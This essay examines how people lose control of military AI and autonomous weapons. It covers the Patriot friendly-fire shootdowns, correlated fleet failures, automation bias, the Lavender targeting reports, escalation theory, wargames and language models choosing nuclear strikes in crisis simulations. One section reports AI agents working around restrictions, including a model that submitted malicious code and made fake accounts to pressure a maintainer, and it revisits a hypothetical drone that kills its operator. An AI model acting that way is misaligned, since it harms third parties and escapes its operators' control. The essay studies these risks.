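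Losing control of autonomous weapons doesn't require very advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and that software far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The best-documented military case involved a weapon that the US Army first fielded in 1984.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

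The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The descending jet matched the computer's criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might use. The battery then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A second, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot.

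The crew's display showed a missile heading at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters had. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

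Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile at the predicted location, and its seeker apparently locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

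The Patriots also did their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas and probably stopped every one. But two of their 11 engagements ended with the loss of a friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a system that wrongly classed only one in 10,000 as a missile would have raised about four false alarms, alongside nine real ones.

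Automation increased the danger of friendly fire. In the first shootdown, a crew approved the launch relying on a computer's label, and in the second, an order to prepare led to an attack without anyone deciding to fire. Soldiers sometimes fired on their own side long before weapons were autonomous, and in the same campaign an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an Iraqi one.

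### Why nobody can rule out rare failures

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", an idea the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next before anyone can respond.

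The accident at Three Mile Island came from a combination of ordinary faults. Moisture from a leaking seal caused the main cooling pumps to shut off. The backup system could not deliver water because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

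Scharre argues that many modern weapons are complex and tightly coupled, and that testing can't cover every combination of events. Even very careful software teams leave about one error in every 10,000 lines of code, so a fighter like the F-35, with more than 20 million lines, would contain some 2,000. Most would never cause a problem, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers certainly knew about the date line, but their tests had not caught the problem.

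Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so it is of limited use to a government deciding whether to buy a weapon. An accident is inevitable in his sense whether it happens every ten years or every ten thousand. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, yet flying is extremely safe. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, attribute these organisations' good safety records to constant wariness and learning from small mistakes. Hawley wants users of automated weapons to copy them, but judged in 2017 that Patriot units still fell short.

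Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools of thought look too narrowly at military software, and blames many accidents on the way armed forces buy and develop it. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and use, so what soldiers learn in the field comes too late to change the design. Airlines also have an advantage over armies because they make millions of similar flights a year and almost nobody is trying to make them crash.

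Newer weapons may be harder to fix after a failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Patriot and the naval system Aegis run on explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a particular result. They can rarely do this with software that has learned from examples. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition software identified patterns that looked like static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Few people would have predicted these errors, though they could anticipate a soldier mistaking a tractor for a tank.

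### One flaw in a whole fleet

Suppose an army's drones make 100,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, they occur a few at a time, so the army has a chance to notice them and correct the software.

Now suppose the same 100,000 attacks come from 1,000 identical drones, each attacking once a day for 100 days. Each day there is a one in a thousand chance that some condition, such as an unusual kind of light, makes every drone choose a wrong target. The expected number of wrong attacks is still 100, but there is about a 90 per cent chance of none at all and about a 10 per cent chance of a day with 1,000 of them, before which the fleet would have made no errors.

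Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same misjudgement at once, because people differ. Copies of a program don't differ, so the same flaw can make a whole fleet fail simultaneously. This risk isn't entirely new, since people can also spread a mistake, for instance when headquarters sends out a faulty map. But of all the malfunction risks, it is the one autonomy comes closest to creating, while it only makes the others worse.

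The damage also depends on how long a weapon can search and how many shots it has. Scharre compares four weapons, including two hypothetical drones, that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects the radar | Time in the air | Likely damage if the software picks wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | A person | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, if one is in view |
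| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person | 8 to 24 hours | One wrong target before the person stops it |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

A person who approves each attack may well miss the first mistake, as the Patriot crew did in Kuwait, but that person can then refuse the next attack.

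### When people stop checking

People find it dull to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and they do it badly. After the 2003 shootdowns, which the US Army's own researchers blamed on automation bias, the American general Michael Vane described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

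Results from experiments are more mixed. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using three features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong.

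In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was good. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated from a statistical model that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the public about 18 per cent.

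The cadets are probably a favourable case. Horowitz acknowledged in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training was unlikely to be typical of the armed forces. The cadets also made their own judgements before seeing any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of AI-recommended targets sees the recommendations first.

The largest military experiments found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the system's recommendations, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced this distrust, which is useful only if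 the recommendation is right and is otherwise dangerous.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people, not specifically soldiers, trusted an AI far too much. Participants judged whether targets were enemies or civilian allies, then heard an AI's random opinion. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to change their minds about someone they had judged a civilian than about someone they had judged an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to make them spare an enemy than mistake a civilian for one.

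Automation bias therefore seems to depend heavily on training, on the stakes and on how a system presents its advice. All these experiments were simulations, in which trust had little time to build. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has watched a weapon perform well for months may check it less carefully than the volunteers did.

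Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from people relying on it too much, not from autonomy itself. This is persuasive for weapons that have a supervisor, but less so for a drone out of radio contact, because even an alert operator cannot check its choices.

### Israel's targeting systems

The most disputed real case involves software that recommends targets to human operators. Israel has used two such systems in Gaza: Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings, and Lavender, which recommends people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly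 to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, including 18 chosen by mistake if the check caught none of them. The Israeli army denied the account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said its systems only helped analysts compare intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

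Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Outsiders cannot check whether the reports were wrong without records of how long each review took, which the army has not published.

The two accounts describe different failures. If officers approved names without properly checking them, people had formal control over the strikes but were not exercising it. If commanders knowingly accepted a high rate of error, they still had control, and training analysts to be more sceptical would not have changed much. The second possibility is in some ways worse, because the deaths of misidentified people would then have resulted from a policy.

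Software can also reduce human control before it makes any recommendation. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one, with AI-assisted sorting that narrows the choices before the commander knows there was a choice to make. The article blames institutions that value speed above deliberation. AI-assisted targeting can also leave far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

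### Deception and takeover by an enemy

Militaries have long tried to misdirect enemy aircraft. In 1940, Britain broadcast false radio signals to disrupt German bombers' navigation. More recently, Ukraine has reportedly used false satellite-navigation signals to send Russian Shahed drones off course, some into Belarus. Iran claimed in 2011 that it had captured an American stealth drone by taking over its controls, but American officials disputed this. There is no confirmed public case of an enemy causing an autonomous weapon to attack its owner's forces.

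Scharre writes that an enemy may interfere with an autonomous weapon by breaking into its software, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable behavior. He cites two researchers who remotely took over the steering, brakes and transmission of some cars in 2015 as evidence that outsiders can break into a moving machine. Unlike many drones, however, those cars were connected to the internet.

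Autonomy makes some of these attacks harder and others easier. A drone with no antenna has no radio link for an enemy to take over in flight, but it depends entirely on what its sensors detect, and no operator can notice that something looks odd. An enemy could also tamper with the software before launch, perhaps through a supplier, and a corrupted update could reach every drone in the fleet.

People can be tricked too, but a trick that fools one drone, such as a good decoy, may fool every drone running the same software. The enemy can also choose when to use it, so a hidden flaw that would cause trouble by chance one day in a thousand could cause it on the first day of an offensive.

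### An AI with an aim nobody gave it

The best-known story of a military AI turning on its operator is hypothetical. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

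*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a real case involving an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

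Anthropic reported more incidents that month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

These incidents show that a capable AI can break limits its operators care about while pursuing a task they set, and that it may cause harm even when it is able to recognise it. They are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the institute ran its test with internet access on and some safeguards off, though a military customer might also want some safeguards off.

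But we can learn very little from the incidents about today's drones, most of which run narrow software. A program that matches shapes in a video image and steers towards them doesn't plan beyond the current flight. It can't create an account, rewrite its instructions or work out that an operator might interfere. If it attacks a bus, it has almost certainly misclassified the bus as a truck, which is an ordinary malfunction.

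General AI agents are more of a concern in the preparation for an attack. An army might use them to write recognition software, plan strikes or direct a swarm. An agent ordered to increase the number of targets destroyed might loosen the criteria for a target, and its operators might see only that the number had risen. No public report describes this happening in a military system. This danger would be largely new, unlike malfunction and deception, because a mine or a homing missile cannot find its own way around a restriction.

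### Testing, limits and human error

Better testing is the usual reply to fears of malfunction, and it helps. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one wrong attack in a thousand, an army needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, which is feasible for a cheap drone. But 3,000 trials in one week would probably miss a flaw that appears only in unusual weather, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

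An army can also require two recognition programs to agree before a drone attacks. If each wrongly accepts one harmless object in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 10,000. But the programs would probably learn from similar pictures and make some of the same mistakes.

Limits on time, area and the number of attacks reduce the damage from a failure, even one nobody foresaw, but don't make failure less likely. For example, an army can launch a few drones, see what they hit and decide whether to launch more. Both this and requiring human approval slow the army down. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for authorisation, and that luckily no more missiles came.

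A timer that switches the weapon off should still work if the recognition software fails, provided the two are separate, but experience with cluster munitions suggests some caution. Israel's M85 bomblets carried a self-destruct device, and their makers put the failure rate at around 1 per cent. Researchers who studied the remains after the 2006 war in Lebanon estimated it at about 10 per cent. If a drone stops responding to commands, its own side would have to stay out of the area, even if it never attacks anyone by mistake. Scharre compares such a drone to a mad guard dog.

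The strongest reply is that people also make terrible mistakes on their own. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An autonomous weapon only needs to do better than crews like this one, and in some tasks it may.

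CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, from an American military research organisation, makes a broader version of this case. It argues that the usual fears ignore how armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process, and that the dangers people fear pose little real risk to civilians and friendly troops. CNA (2018) gives an example from Afghanistan, where from 2009 international forces studied normal civilian activity in an area before they attacked. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions did not appear to suffer. This is good evidence that control before an attack can save lives, but such control helps less with a weapon that searches a large area for hours.

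Comparing average error rates also ignores when the errors happen. A drone that makes half as many mistakes as a soldier is an improvement if the mistakes happen one at a time and the army can learn from each, but a lower average is not enough if they might all happen at once. An army could reasonably trust such drones in small groups but refuse to launch a thousand together.

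## Whether autonomy makes wars start or spread more easily

If an autonomous weapon hits a rival state by mistake, that state's retaliation may do more damage than the original strike. A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or spreads to new places or countries. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, treat the moves from non-violent to violent acts, and from conventional to nuclear weapons, as the clearest forms of escalation. Governments often escalate deliberately, because they expect to win or to frighten the enemy into stopping. Escalation is inadvertent when no government intended it. It may begin with a malfunction, or with an attack that one side meant as limited and the other took for the start of a larger war.

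People who expect autonomy to make wars more likely argue that machines react too fast for leaders to intervene, that they handle signals badly, that they make it easier to start using force, and that fear of a fast attack gives governments a reason to strike first. Making force easier to use would mainly increase deliberate escalation, while speed and misread signals would cause inadvertent escalation. Fear of a fast attack combines the two, since a government would start the war on purpose but only because it thought war was coming anyway.

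### Reactions too fast to stop

The argument from speed holds only if rival forces face each other with weapons that can fire without approval. These weapons must fire in response to each other's attacks, each response must be stronger than the attack before it, and all this must happen before anyone in authority can stop it.

Suppose each side answers with 1.2 times the force it has just received. After ten exchanges, the force has grown about sixfold. If each exchange takes one minute, all ten take ten minutes, and a president might not hear of them until they were over. If a person has to approve every response and takes six hours to decide, the same ten exchanges take two and a half days. More importantly, that person can choose a weaker response or none. If one side's commanders stop responding after three exchanges, the force is only 1.7 times what it was at the start.

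Whether retaliation escalates depends on the size of each response as well as its speed. If each side answered with 0.8 times the force it received, the force would fall to about a tenth of its original level after ten responses. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles doesn't fire at whoever launched them, so it cannot drive escalation of this kind, however quickly it reacts. Nearly all the very fast autonomous weapons in service are defensive in this way. Attack drones take minutes or hours to arrive, and people still decide when to launch them.

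That could change if combat comes to demand reactions faster than any person's, a prediction that *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses. According to CNAS, some Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that leaders might then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end the war. This is plausible for a fleet under missile attack, but less so for a whole war, because armies have to move fuel and ammunition and a battle fought at machine speed soon uses up its weapons.

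More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. In 1914, people made every decision, and European governments had about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and the start of general war.

### The 2010 flash crash

Writers who worry about speed sometimes warn of "flash wars", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the feared effects of military AI. It alludes to the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated programs were doing much of the trading and American share prices plunged within minutes. The Dow Jones index was briefly down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, before it recovered most of the loss. The programs followed their own rules and together produced a crash that nobody had planned and their owners did not want.

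The comparison with war fails in several ways, some of which suggest war would be worse. A futures exchange in Chicago automatically halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades. Two countries at war have no comparable institution that can halt them both, and deaths cannot be reversed.

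But war also has limits that markets lack. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second because they only have to move data, while a drone has to fly to its target and an army runs out of drones. The trading programs were also connected to the same markets all day, whereas rival weapons meet only when governments send them near each other. The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can surprise their owners, but very weak evidence of how fast or how far a war would grow.

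Cyber warfare is a closer match, since it also consists of moving data. An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders against cyber and electronic attacks will have to let programs respond alone, because human involvement would cause critical delays.

### Signals that machines miss

Crises often stay limited because each side shows through its actions how far it means to go. A captain who wants to avoid a fight may slow down or point the ship's guns away. These signals work only if the sender controls them and the receiver understands them. A machine may send a signal nobody intended, or miss one that a person would notice. Recognition software might treat the ship with its guns turned away like any other armed ship in range. A rival who cannot tell whether a person ordered an attack may assume that someone did. RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than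 people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

People misread signals too. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board, after Soviet commanders mistook it for an American spy plane. A machine could be easier to predict than a nervous captain if, for example, a rival knew that an autonomous patrol boat never fired at anything more than five kilometres away. But few navies would reveal such a rule.

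Autonomy may also give governments a way out of a crisis, since they can blame an attack on a malfunction and apologise. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim, so its rival might not believe an honest apology. The argument about signals is most convincing where machines meet with nobody watching, because people deciding how to respond can at least telephone the other side and ask.

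### Force that costs less to start

Lin-Greenberg (2019) reports in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that many scholars and officials fear states will use force more often if their weapons keep soldiers out of danger. Leaders hold back partly because their own people may die. Drones remove much of that risk, so leaders may use force in disputes they would otherwise have left alone, and each use could start a war. If this effect exists, remotely piloted drones already produce it, and autonomy would strengthen it by letting an army send more drones than it has pilots.

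The best objection is that losing a drone angers a state less than losing a pilot, so each incident is less likely to escalate. Drones could therefore cause more incidents but fewer wars. The table shows how these two effects might combine, using invented numbers and assuming that incidents are independent.

| Aircraft used | Incidents a year | Chance that each leads to war | Chance of at least one war |
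|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Drones, with some restraint | 30 | 2% | 45% |
| Drones, with strong restraint | 30 | 1% | 26% |

If drones triple the number of incidents, they make war less likely only if they also cut the risk of war from each incident to less than about a third of what it was. Anyone who claims that drones are stabilising or destabilising overall needs to know how they change both the number of incidents and the risk from each one, and researchers have mostly studied the risk from each one.

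### The temptation to strike first

Fast weapons may also make waiting dangerous. If a surprise attack by autonomous weapons could destroy much of a country's forces before they responded, the side hit first would lose far more than the side that struck. In a crisis, each government would know that the other had the same reason to strike first, which would make both more afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral during the Cold War. War on the Rocks applies his ideas to AI and warns that faster decisions add to the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

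Suppose a country would lose 30 units if it struck first, 50 if its rival did, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first makes sense only if its leaders put the chance of an attack above 60 per cent. If faster weapons raise the loss from being hit first to 100 units, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. A weaker suspicion is then enough to make the leaders start a war, even if they want one no more than before.

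However, the same technology could make waiting safer. Thirty bombers on a runway are much easier to destroy in one attack than thousands of small drones in barns and garages. A country that relied on such drones could keep fighting after an attack. Large nuclear powers could probably still retaliate, even if AI made their forces easier to find. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype in predictions that military AI will transform deterrence.

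But leaders may believe otherwise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that before 1914 many people thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender. The article argues that a similar belief about AI is now common. It also says that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around defences, could cut the time for deciding on a nuclear response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Like the Poseidon torpedo, these weapons would probably fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

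### RAND's wargame

No two armies with large autonomous forces have fought each other, so researchers use wargames, in which people play out an imaginary conflict. RAND published the best-known one in 2020, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had many autonomous systems.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article describes how the game unfolded. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. This bewildered the American players,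 and the blockade failed.

In the game, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

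RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by the moves alone, the game supports the other arguments better. The Americans could not work out what the AI's blockade meant, which was a failure of signalling. China may have thought that sinking uncrewed ships and shooting down drones carried little risk because nobody died, which fits the argument that states use force more readily when fewer lives are at stake. The missile defences were probably the fastest systems in play, and putting them on automatic provoked nothing. The American and Japanese players decided to sink the submarine, which turned a contest between machines into a war with casualties.

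Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. Handing control to a machine makes it harder for a government to back down, so its threats may look more credible.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because commanders can hold back and losses are less painful. It considered the most dangerous combination to be machines making the decisions while people are exposed to attack. In the wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the dangerous one, yet China took the initiative and made its opponents withdraw. If real commanders concluded that the riskier arrangement gives an advantage, they might choose it. But this was one game, and different players might have ended it after the failed blockade.

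### Experiments with a shot-down aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, turned a wargame into an experiment by running it several times and changing only one detail. Teams of national security professionals responded to a crisis in which another country had shot down an American aircraft. Lin-Greenberg told some teams, chosen at random, that the aircraft was a drone and the others that it had a crew, and later checked the findings with a survey experiment.

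None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*. Lin-Greenberg theorizes that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. He writes in his book that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", Space Daily reports. A state can shoot down a drone to show its anger without killing anyone.

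Random assignment makes it likely that the presence of a crew caused the difference. But the experiment starts after an aircraft is lost, so it doesn't test whether leaders would send drones on more missions. Real leaders have also been more restrained than these teams. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered bombing North Korea but decided against it. Leaders' responses to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft may therefore differ less in practice.

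Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) also cautions that Chinese or Russian officers might respond differently. It reports that when players could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft, some chose the bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams wanted to send both. RAND's players likewise suggested that crewed forces may deter better. A country that replaces its pilots with drones to avoid escalation may therefore make its threats less effective.

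Most importantly, the experiment concerns a state that loses a drone. When an autonomous weapon kills a foreign crew, the other state has lost people, and nothing in the results suggests that its government would show restraint.

### Real drone shootdowns

On 20 June 2019, when tension between the United States and Iran was high, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large and expensive American surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the two countries avoided a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump's account supports this. He said he called off air strikes shortly before they were due because they might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate for shooting down an unmanned drone. But the strikes nearly went ahead, so the fact that the aircraft was a drone did not guarantee restraint.

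In February 2018, by contrast, a drone set off an escalating clash between Israel and Syria within hours. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent jets to bomb the base it had been controlled from. Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets, injuring its crew, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes on Syrian and Iranian targets. Israel reacted to the drone because it cared more about the intrusion than about whether anyone was on board. But its biggest response came only after it lost a crewed aircraft, as Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict.

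In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland called for consultations with its allies, but nobody attacked Russia in response. In all three cases people had chosen the drones' missions or routes, so the cases are evidence about uncrewed weapons and only indirectly about autonomous ones.

Countries could reduce the risk from such encounters by agreeing how uncrewed craft should behave near each other. Players in a CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense. Predictable behaviour by one side can prevent some collisions even when the two sides don't trust each other.

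### Language models in crisis games

Other studies test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as national leaders or their advisers. Rivera and colleagues ran the study that made the subject prominent. Eight copies of a model each played an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each of three starting scenarios ten times per model.

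Every model escalated at first, and all of them built up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rate was 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. That version's explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training makes a large difference.

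*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested newer models in a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

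At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

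GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

### Why the results differ so much

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported much less alarming results in August. Each of the eight models tested chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied details such as which country the model was advising, then asked each model each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

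| Study | What the models did | How often they used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played eight countries for 14 days | At most about 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for the model without safety training |
| Payne | Played two rival leaders over many turns | In 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered single questions | In less than 2% of answers |

Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than individual decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of such games would have included it. AI Frontiers wrote that the models in Payne's study reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which makes the result sound much worse than it was. But counting does not explain the whole gap. Payne's models faced an opponent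 that was also escalating, and some were told in their scenarios that an opportunity might not come again.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in policy. According to the same study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

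Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can make it escalate less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Making its output less random cut its escalation score by 48 per cent, and telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent. They take this as a reason not to restrict such models in national security work. It is equally a reason for caution, because a hurried staff officer may leave those instructions out, and advice about nuclear war is unreliable if one added sentence can change it.

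Comparisons with people are also mixed. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But in a game about Taiwan described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people kept escalating while the AI played defensively. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six models in four crises and found that the models' choices were much like people's at first but later diverged. The models' stated reasons were mostly about stability and cooperation.

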